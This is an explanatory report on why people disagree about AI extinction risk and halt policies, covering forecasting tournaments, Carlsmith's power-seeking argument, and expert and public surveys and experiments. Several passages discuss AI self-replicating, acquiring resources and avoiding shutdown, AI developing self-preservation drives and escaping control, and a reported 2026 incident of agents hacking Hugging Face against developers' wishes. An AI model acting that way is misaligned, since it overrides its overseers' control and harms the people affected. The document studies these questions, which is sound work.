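### Rejecting a halt while accepting the danger

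Someone could be sure that advanced AI would have its own goals and still oppose halting its development because of the power needed to enforce a halt. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj, a blogger who advised the US government on chip export controls, argues that strict control of the world's computing power could create a permanent authoritarian society. The blogger thinks such a society could be worse than no future, and that the danger is greatest while democracies are weakening.

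Part of the argument is that AI chips have many more legitimate uses than uranium. Uranium is mainly useful for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can control it without monitoring the people who use the electricity. The blogger spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses of chips without invading everyone's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. The post still accepts some export controls and checks on customers.

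Carlsmith takes the risk of losing control of AI as a starting point and shares Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about power, but is more comfortable than they are with domestic licensing. A licensing body needn't control AI itself, just as an aviation regulator can decide which planes are safe without building any. But there is no neutral regulator between rival countries. If Chinese officials helped to review an American company's safety case, the United States would expect them to pass the company's methods to Chinese laboratories. Everyone could share their methods, perhaps in a single project, but that would concentrate a great deal of power. Checking for secret research would also require much more intrusive surveillance than counting chips.

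Carlsmith concludes that such costs could outweigh the benefits of the available forms of restraint even if a significant risk of misalignment remained. But Carlsmith also challenges people who always oppose restraint. If they admit that slowing down might be humanity's only way to survive, their position in that case amounts to "our plan is to die".

The AI Futures Project disputes that a halt has to concentrate power. It argues that an agreement between the United States and China to slow down would reduce concentration of power as well as misalignment. This claim is more plausible for a treaty that leaves many companies in business than for one that merges them into a single project.

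Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a less clear example of someone who accepts the danger but rejects a halt. In a post that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. But he thinks it is possible to build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, so his opposition to a halt depends on his view of alignment as well as politics. Lifland, whose team wants an immediate pause, would resume development only if talks with China failed.

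It is hard to say how many people's views depend on what they think of state power. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast and found that guests disagreed about existential risk mainly because their forecasts and causal beliefs differed. That suggests political principles play a smaller part. But the study covered opinions on risk, and a guest's views on state power might not come up until someone asked what governments should do.

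### Insurance for people who doubt the danger

Someone who doubts that AI will have its own goals could support a halt as insurance. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, but they wouldn't pay a premium close to the value of the house. A doubter would give up a lot by supporting a long halt, because it could delay new medicines and much else. Carlsmith's idea of "building the brakes", or gaining the ability to stop AI development if the evidence gets stronger, should require less sacrifice. It would still give governments new powers, so a doubter who mainly feared the state might oppose that too.

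A government might make a similar calculation. Carlsmith gives a simple model in which the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have a strong reason to rush if the rival is rushing. But if the rival is holding back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so holding back could be in your own interest even if nobody forced you to.

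A government that estimated all three risks at zero would have no such reason to hold back. Carlsmith thinks it might still join an agreement, either to stop a rival from using AI to gain military supremacy or to gain time to prepare for AI-assisted bioterrorism. It would be protecting itself from what other people might do with AI, so it could want the agreement to end once it felt safe from them, even if alignment remained unsolved.

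## What forecasting studies show about the sources of disagreement

Sceptics about AI risk often put the chance of disaster a hundred times lower than people who are worried. The Forecasting Research Institute has spent several years trying to find out why. It began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity from June to October 2022. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the difference was largest for AI. The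 organisers rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments, yet neither group changed the other's mind much.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the 38 tournament questions that already have answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

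The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. This is weak evidence about whether the experts are right about extinction. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on the price of green hydrogen, for example, but being good at forecasting hydrogen prices may not make someone a good judge of AI.

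### Eight weeks of argument

One possible explanation was that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, recommended many of them.

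Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

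The discussions contributed little even to that small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started taking AI more seriously. OpenAI had released GPT-4 just before the project began. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), with a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

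Each group could describe most of the other's best arguments, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned side left out the first argument on that group's own list, which was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

The omission may matter, because the two groups had opposite starting points. Sceptics tended to say that a long chain of things would have to go wrong. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a catastrophe needs five steps, each with a 25% chance, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival needs four things to go right, each with a 95% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. None of these inputs seems extreme, but the results are close to the two groups' medians.

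In one call, a sceptic argued that the world was too complicated for anyone's theory of disaster to come true as described. The concerned participant asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" and argued that most unpredicted outcomes might be bad for people too. They ended the call without settling this disagreement, which isn't really about AI.

### What the two groups expected

The groups did agree that powerful AI was coming. They defined it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance of it by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If we treat each group's medians as one person's beliefs, the concerned person sees about a 23% chance that powerful AI would lead to catastrophe, and the sceptic about 0.13%. Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about what happens once powerful AI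 exists.

The two groups disagreed about how long people would stay in charge. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in events was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three sceptics answered "never". In follow-up interviews, sceptics said that some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and people might choose not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that by 2100 someone would have developed powerful AI but it would not be in wide use, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

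The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, including extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI making people's lives much worse.

| When a very bad outcome happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

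80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. The two groups agree partly because the question is broader, and sceptics find a miserable future much more plausible than human extinction. For the period before 2100, the concerned group's estimate in this table is less than five times the sceptics' estimate, whereas for existential catastrophe it was about 170 times as high.

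### How much of the gap is about AI's goals?

Rosenberg and colleagues think four disagreements explain much of the gap:

- how long it will take for AI to go far beyond human ability in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would still be difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

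AI's goals are one of the four. The researchers identified these disagreements from participants' forecasts and comments, and didn't estimate how much each contributed.

The sceptics mostly accepted that AI could develop dangerous goals but saw no strong reason to expect it. One pointed out that nobody has ever tried to exterminate every cockroach. Others thought that the drawbacks of deception and violence would outweigh the benefits for an AI, or that training on human data would give it human values. A concerned participant replied that someone will eventually give a very capable AI an unlimited goal, and that other AIs that were safe only because of limits on what they could do wouldn't be able to stop it.

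Some sceptics expected AI to remain more like a tool than an agent. Others expected it to be an agent that shared human values or that institutions and other AIs could control. Only the first reason for optimism depends on AI lacking goals.

The forecasts of extinction by 2100 give a rough idea of how much AI's own behaviour matters.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Ratio |
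|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |

The gap is much larger when the AI acts on its own intentions than when a person misuses it. If the sceptics were optimistic only because killing everyone is difficult, the first and last rows should have similar ratios, since it would be difficult for a person or an AI. On a logarithmic scale, the gap over misuse is 44% as large as the gap over intentional extinction by AI, which leaves 56% for whatever is different about an AI acting for itself.

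That difference includes both AI's goals and whether an AI could escape control and defeat people without human help, so goals might account for much less than 56%. The calculation also relies on medians of tiny probabilities from very few people. Even so, it is some evidence that the groups disagree about more than AI's power.

### Looking for evidence that would settle it

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of the best and spent about an hour on each of four questions, all but one of which would have an answer by 2030. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and what the risk of existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

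Rosenberg and colleagues scored the questions in two ways. The value of information is how much someone expects the answer to a question to change their own forecast. A question about an event that would be very alarming but will almost certainly not happen gets a low score. The value of discrimination is how much closer two people's forecasts would be, on average, once they knew the answer.

The best question by the second measure was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could find effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The study illustrates the scoring with a sceptic, "Blake", and a concerned participant, "Yael".

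| | Blake's estimate of the risk | Yael's estimate of the risk | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before knowing the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave a 15% chance of a yes and Yael gave 31.5%. The researchers combined these using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 22%. The expected gap is therefore about 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or 21.6 points. That is about one point, or roughly 5%, smaller than before. The study's own measure, which uses logarithms, gives 5.35%.

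A yes would push Blake and Yael further apart, but the expected gap shrinks because a no is more likely and would make Yael less worried. Yael's 22.9% already takes both answers into account, so Yael couldn't consistently expect to become less worried on average. The expected fall in Yael's worry comes from combining Yael's probability of a yes with Blake's lower one.

No question did much better, partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. Events before 2030 may also reveal little about the rest of the century. The researchers didn't ask how people would react to several answers together, so the 5% isn't a limit on the combined effect of all the evidence.

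The METR question doesn't separate goals from ability very well. The quick version had the label "Evidence of misalignment", but all three parts are about what models can do. A model might be able to avoid being switched off but never try, or it might try and fail. One sceptic objected that the models might only just have these abilities, and that the question didn't require them to harm anyone.

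A question about alignment separates the two better. Both groups gave a median chance of 5% that, by 2030, there would be a solution in principle to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. If that happened, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk would fall from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%. Seven of the ten sceptics who answered would become at least slightly less worried, but their estimates had little room to fall.

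This is close to the test of exchanging one belief at a time. The concerned group would lose most of its worry if it were confident about alignment, but the sceptics' low estimates don't seem to depend on expecting a solution. Fear of misaligned goals may therefore be essential to the concerned group's view without explaining why the sceptics disagree.

Distrust between the groups makes this result harder to interpret. The concerned group was to choose the experts who would decide whether the alignment problem had a solution, and sceptics might not have believed them. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, but the sceptics' median wouldn't change. The sceptics would pay more attention if superforecasters became worried. For each group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was about people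 it already trusted.

Several popular topics were poor cruxes. Faster American economic growth would not change the median participant's view in either group. The median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. Both groups estimated that such a success would leave their views roughly unchanged, so the mathematical results of 2026 might not have persuaded them.

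### Carlsmith's argument, one premise at a time

Another way to find the source of a disagreement is to divide one argument into premises and ask people for a probability for each. Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best humans at important tasks, makes and carries out plans, and understands how power would help it. Carlsmith gave these probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true:

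1. People will be able to build such AI, at an affordable cost, by 2070: 65%.
2. They will have strong incentives to build it: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage: 65%.
5. This will grow until humanity permanently loses power: 40%.
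6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%. Low and high guesses for the premises give overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%, so moderate disagreements about each premise can produce a very large disagreement about the result.

Reviewers and superforecasters have since given their own probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. Nate Soares of MIRI put the overall probability at about 77%. He gave three numbers instead of six because he worried that multiplying many premises makes people underestimate risk. To compare his numbers with Carlsmith's, we can multiply Carlsmith's probabilities for the second, fourth, fifth and sixth premises, which gives about 20%.

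| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure ÷ Carlsmith's | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build the AI by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 | 10% |
| Avoiding unintended power-seeking is much harder | 40% | 95% | 2.4 | 32% |
| The remaining steps to catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 | 58% |
| Total | 5% | 77% | 15 | 100% |

The last column uses the same logarithmic method as the earlier example with invented numbers.

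Soares's 95% for the third row implies at least 95% for each of the four steps it combines, because a product of probabilities can't be greater than any one of them. If we compare those figures with Carlsmith's, the step at which humanity loses power accounts for about a third of the whole gap. The step at which AI seeks power and does enormous damage accounts for about 15%, the incentives to build it for about 7%, and the last step for very little.

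The third and fourth premises, which are most directly about AI's goals, therefore account for almost half of this gap, much more than the 11% in the example with invented numbers. The disagreement about goals is mostly about whether they will be dangerous. Carlsmith's definition of the AI already includes making and carrying out plans, so doubt about whether AI will pursue goals at all falls under the first premise, which accounts for only 10% of the gap.

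*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) similarly separates the claim that AI will develop misaligned goals from the claim that misaligned AI will seek power to achieve them. People who expect AI to have strange but modest aims, for example, accept the first claim and reject the second.

Comparing Soares with Carlsmith can't show why sceptics disagree with either of them, because both take the danger seriously. The sceptics in the 2023 study put a 90% chance on powerful AI being developed by 2100, but many doubted the later steps in the argument that it would be dangerous.

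### A newer panel of experts

Participants in both studies gave their views before AI agents could do long projects and before the security incidents of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, to track how opinions change.

The institute first presented the answers to an early question about scenarios for AI progress as the probabilities that panellists gave to each scenario. The question had instead asked what share of panellists would later choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A panellist could expect 30% of colleagues to choose the fastest scenario and still be almost sure that progress would be slower, just as a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate has a 90% chance of winning. The institute changed the wording of its report after a reader of *Introducing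 LEAP*, its 2025 post about the panel, criticised the question.

### From a forecast to a policy

These studies are better evidence about forecasts than about the two camps' policies. The 2023 study had only 22 participants, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed, and neither group represented the normal-technology authors or campaigners who want a halt. The participants also found it hard to predict how future events would change their minds. Asked what the risk would be if two increasingly deadly AI incidents happened, concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37% with ten minutes to consider the question and 17% with about an hour.

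People who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely may still support strict policies. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. A researcher who looked only at the forecasts would have put that person on the opposite side from people who might want the same laws.

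## Which beliefs go with support for AI policies in surveys

Surveys can measure people's beliefs, the policies they support, or the link between the two. Only the link bears directly on what divides people over AI policy, and surveys measure it least often.

Several American polls from September 2026 measured either beliefs about AI or policy preferences, but not both. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two thirds of respondents thought there was a moderate risk of this. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a policy preference. These results don't show how many people hold both views. Even if the same people had answered both polls, as few as 35% of them might have held both.

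Preferences also depend on the options a survey offers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, although the bill that 68% supported would ban superintelligence permanently. For its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), the polling group AIPI gave 1,007 likely voters forced choices, most of which paired a policy with the strongest objection to it. This format is better for finding out what people would accept, but it still leaves their reasons unclear.

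### AI experts

One small survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), looked for the link among experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but only 111 took part. Most of the safety researchers among the participants came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Field then looked at which answers went together, using correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are zero when two answers are unrelated. The answers formed two clusters. People with the "AI as controllable tool" view tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Those with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view expected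 advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. A respondent could hold some opinions from each cluster.

The only policy question was when "we" should build AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options ranged from never to as fast as possible. People with the tool view tended to want AGI sooner. Respondents who wanted it soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who wanted it never built rated it 1.8. This links a belief to a preference about timing, but someone who thinks nobody should build AGI might still not trust a government to ban it.

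"Uncontrollable agent" also combines goals with capability, because an AI that people can't turn off must both act in ways that keep it running and be capable enough to succeed. Field's averages for two groups of respondents can be used to roughly separate goals from capability.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation and control drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.36 |
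| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 0.52 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 1.17 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.32 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 |

The two groups differed least on whether AI will have goals and much more on how close AGI is and whether people could switch it off. This is only weak evidence because the survey included very few safety researchers, probably seven, since all their averages are multiples of one seventh.

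Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. The paper reports that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but its detailed results show that 21% knew the idea fairly well or better, 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. Among respondents who knew instrumental convergence fairly well, 29% thought AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others.

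Reading about safety may make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to read about it. Field tried to change respondents' minds by giving each of them one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article. None had a clear effect. This result doesn't support Field's explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because a short extract is a weak substitute for years of reading.

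*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a different impression of the field, based on a much larger survey of 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Only 3% of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" concerned existential risk. The team concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. But someone can take extinction seriously and still worry more about fraud next year. The 3% also excludes answers that the team categorized separately, such as "alignment and control" (4%) and "disempowerment" (1%).

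According to Tech Brew (2025), four in ten of the researchers surveyed opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% favored it. About half thought AGI was inevitable, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that this group was much more likely to want the fastest possible development. The group was also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of the others). Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable didn't necessarily expect it soon, and the survey didn't define AGI.

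The newest survey of AI researchers suggests more caution. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Almost any of the beliefs in dispute could lead someone to that policy preference.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 experts about AI that does AI research. They tended to see it as a high-priority risk because it would make other risks arrive sooner, but they doubted that red lines would work and preferred transparency. They shared much of the AI Futures Project's concern about recursive self-improvement without supporting the kind of limits it wants.

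Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that 46% of foreign policy experts expect the ability to build frontier AI to remain with a few actors in 2035, while 54% expect it to spread to dozens. Those who expect it to remain with a few have more reason to think nonproliferation restrictions could work. But the survey covered predictions, so we don't know whether they want such restrictions.

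### The public

In the Sentience Institute's 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the best-known public survey on these questions, 63% of American respondents supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024). The public seems to care whether AI can feel anything, though this matters little to either camp's policies. Some people may want to avoid creating machines that suffer, rather than seeing sentient AI as more dangerous. AI researchers surveyed in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), by contrast, mostly rejected a government ban on AI with subjective experience.

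Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used a 2023 supplement to the AIMS survey to study how beliefs about AI relate to support for AI policies. The 1,099 respondents answered mostly on seven-point scales. The researchers measured perceived risk by averaging agreement with "AI is likely to cause human extinction" and three statements about harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations. They measured support for slowing AI with items such as "I support public campaigns to slow down AI development". They also measured support for bans on AGI "smarter than humans", on the data centres needed to train it, and on sentient AI.

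The table shows the change in support associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each belief, holding the other beliefs and respondents' demographics fixed. Changes in support are also in standard deviations.

| Belief or attitude | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
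| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Conservative politics | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |

Perceived risk is the strongest predictor of support. Respondents who rated the risk about 1.6 points higher on the seven-point scale tended to rate their support for bans about one point higher. But the risk measure combines extinction with any personal harm, which could include losing a job or being cheated by a chatbot, so a respondent could score highly without thinking that AI will ever have goals. The statistical model includes no measure of AI's autonomy or of how soon people expect powerful AI.

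The result for trust in government shows how much these figures depend on what else is in the model. Answers to the single question about trust in governments correlated negatively with support for slowing AI (−0.28). The sign reverses in the full model because people who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies and AI itself. Among people with equal trust in the companies and the technology, those who trusted governments more were more supportive of slowing AI.

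Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as riskier, and those who knew more about it, agreed more strongly that "AI requires regulation". Ideology, trust in government and trust in technology companies made no significant difference. The result for technology companies seems to conflict with the American one, but agreeing that AI requires some regulation, as Narayanan and Kapoor would, commits a person to much less than supporting a slowdown.

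Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals whose features varied at random. Proposals that put safety ahead of innovation had a 12-point advantage, about four times the effect of choosing government over private regulation or international over national rules. The preference for safety was stronger among people who found AI risky or unpredictable. However, the question about unpredictability concerned AI's consequences for society, which can be unpredictable even if AI has no goals. The researchers could randomize the proposals' features but not people's beliefs, so the link between perceived risk and preferring safety is a correlation.

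### Why a correlation isn't enough

If a survey finds that people who see AI as an agent are much more likely to support a ban, the belief might cause the support, but distrust of AI companies could produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 people distrust the companies and 100 trust them. Of those who distrust them, 80 see AI as an agent, perhaps because they pay more attention to stories about AI going wrong, compared with 20 of those who trust them. Whether or not they see AI as an agent, 80% of people who distrust the companies want a ban, as do 20% of people who trust them.

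| | People who see AI as an agent | People who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust AI companies | 80, of whom 64 want a ban | 20, of whom 16 want a ban |
| Trust AI companies | 20, of whom 4 want a ban | 80, of whom 16 want a ban |
| Total | 100, of whom 68 want a ban | 100, of whom 32 want a ban |

The gap is 36 points, but persuading someone that AI is an agent would not change their view of a ban. Researchers can adjust for trust if they measured it, but not for causes they didn't think of. Support for a ban could also shape people's beliefs, if those who want one because of their jobs then pick up other arguments for it. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test causes with their data and call for experiments.

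### Experiments that change what people read

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) came close to testing the effect of agency in four experiments with 2,702 Americans, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. Participants read about a fictional assistant called Corion. In one version, Corion couldn't turn itself on. In another, it switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, dropped its maths calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. Other versions described whether Corion had feelings.

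People believed the descriptions of Corion they read. In the first experiment, they rated the autonomous version 75 out of 100 for autonomy and the other version 12. In all three experiments that varied autonomy, reading about the autonomous version made people see AI as more harmful but did not significantly change their support for banning advanced AI. Describing Corion as sentient raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in another and had no effect in the largest.

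Fear of AI and support for bans had correlations of 0.45 to 0.58 across the experiments, and the results don't rule out that fear leads to support. Autonomy increased fear only a little. In the first experiment, it raised perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations. If the correlation of 0.51 were entirely causal, support for bans should have risen by about 0.14, too little to detect reliably with 254 people. But the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, makes it unlikely that autonomy changed support by much more than 0.1 in either direction.

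Corion was also fairly harmless. It had its own goals, but its employer lost only some arithmetic work because of them. The case for a halt is about AI that has goals in conflict with people's and is powerful enough to win. An experiment with a hostile or much more capable Corion might have had a different result.

The best experiment on the expected speed of AI progress concerned jobs. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes a study by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 (the date is from ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*). Some respondents read that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and a control group got no date. Reading any of the forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment, but an earlier date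 didn't increase support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that forecasts of when AI would arrive didn't meaningfully change when people expected job losses to happen. The experiment therefore can't show that expecting AI sooner leaves people's policy views unchanged, because it measured the effect of hearing a date rather than believing it. The policies it asked about also didn't include a halt to AI development.

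Messages can change support for regulation without mentioning AI's goals. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some of their 2,142 American respondents a positive account of AI's effect on the environment. This account lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidising it.

Two other projects compared fears of catastrophe with more ordinary worries, but neither measured policy support. In a message test with 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and existential risk the least. In three experiments with 10,800 people, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* found that talk of extinction did not draw attention away from present harms such as bias.

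The message test predates the incidents of 2026, which may have made catastrophe more believable. Engagious (2026) ran focus groups that August, just as details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. In the first round, many participants dismissed warnings about future AI as conjecture. For the second round, the researchers replaced references to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei with a simple account of the hack, and participants found the argument much more persuasive. Most hadn't heard of the hack, and many were horrified.

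The story was about AI doing something its developers didn't want, so it may have worked by making people think of AI as an agent. It could equally have worked by showing them that AI was already very good at hacking, or that AI companies were careless. It also replaced three famous men, whom some participants may have disliked. No version of the script changed only one of these things, so it is impossible to tell which mattered.

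### The survey nobody has run

None of these studies includes beliefs about AI's goals and beliefs about its speed in the same model of policy support. Field asked about both but mainly reported how pairs of answers were related. None of the experiments compared how arguments about AI's own goals, human misuse and job loss affect support for the same policy.

A better survey would ask separately whether AI will pursue goals nobody gave it, whether those goals will conflict with people's, how much it will outperform people who use AI, and how soon. It would also ask how much evidence respondents think a government needs before it restricts something, and how much they trust governments with that power. It would need to name specific policies, such as a disclosure law, funding for hospital security, a ban on open-weight models and an international halt, because someone could support the first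 two and oppose the others.

Half of the respondents could then read about an AI that does what its owners ask, and half about one with its own aims. Within each half, the AI would arrive in either two or thirty years and be either slightly or vastly better than people with AI tools. The researchers would check that each description had changed the intended belief before looking at support for policies. They would need about 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations from any one of the three changes. Testing whether the AI's goals matter more when it is vastly more capable would require about 12,500 people to detect a difference of the same size.

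Even that would mainly explain disagreements among the public. Few people have read MIRI's draft treaty or Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, and what changes the public's minds may not change the minds of the people who wrote them. The two camps are small enough that researchers could ask each member the same questions, and then ask which policies they would drop if they changed their answer to each one.
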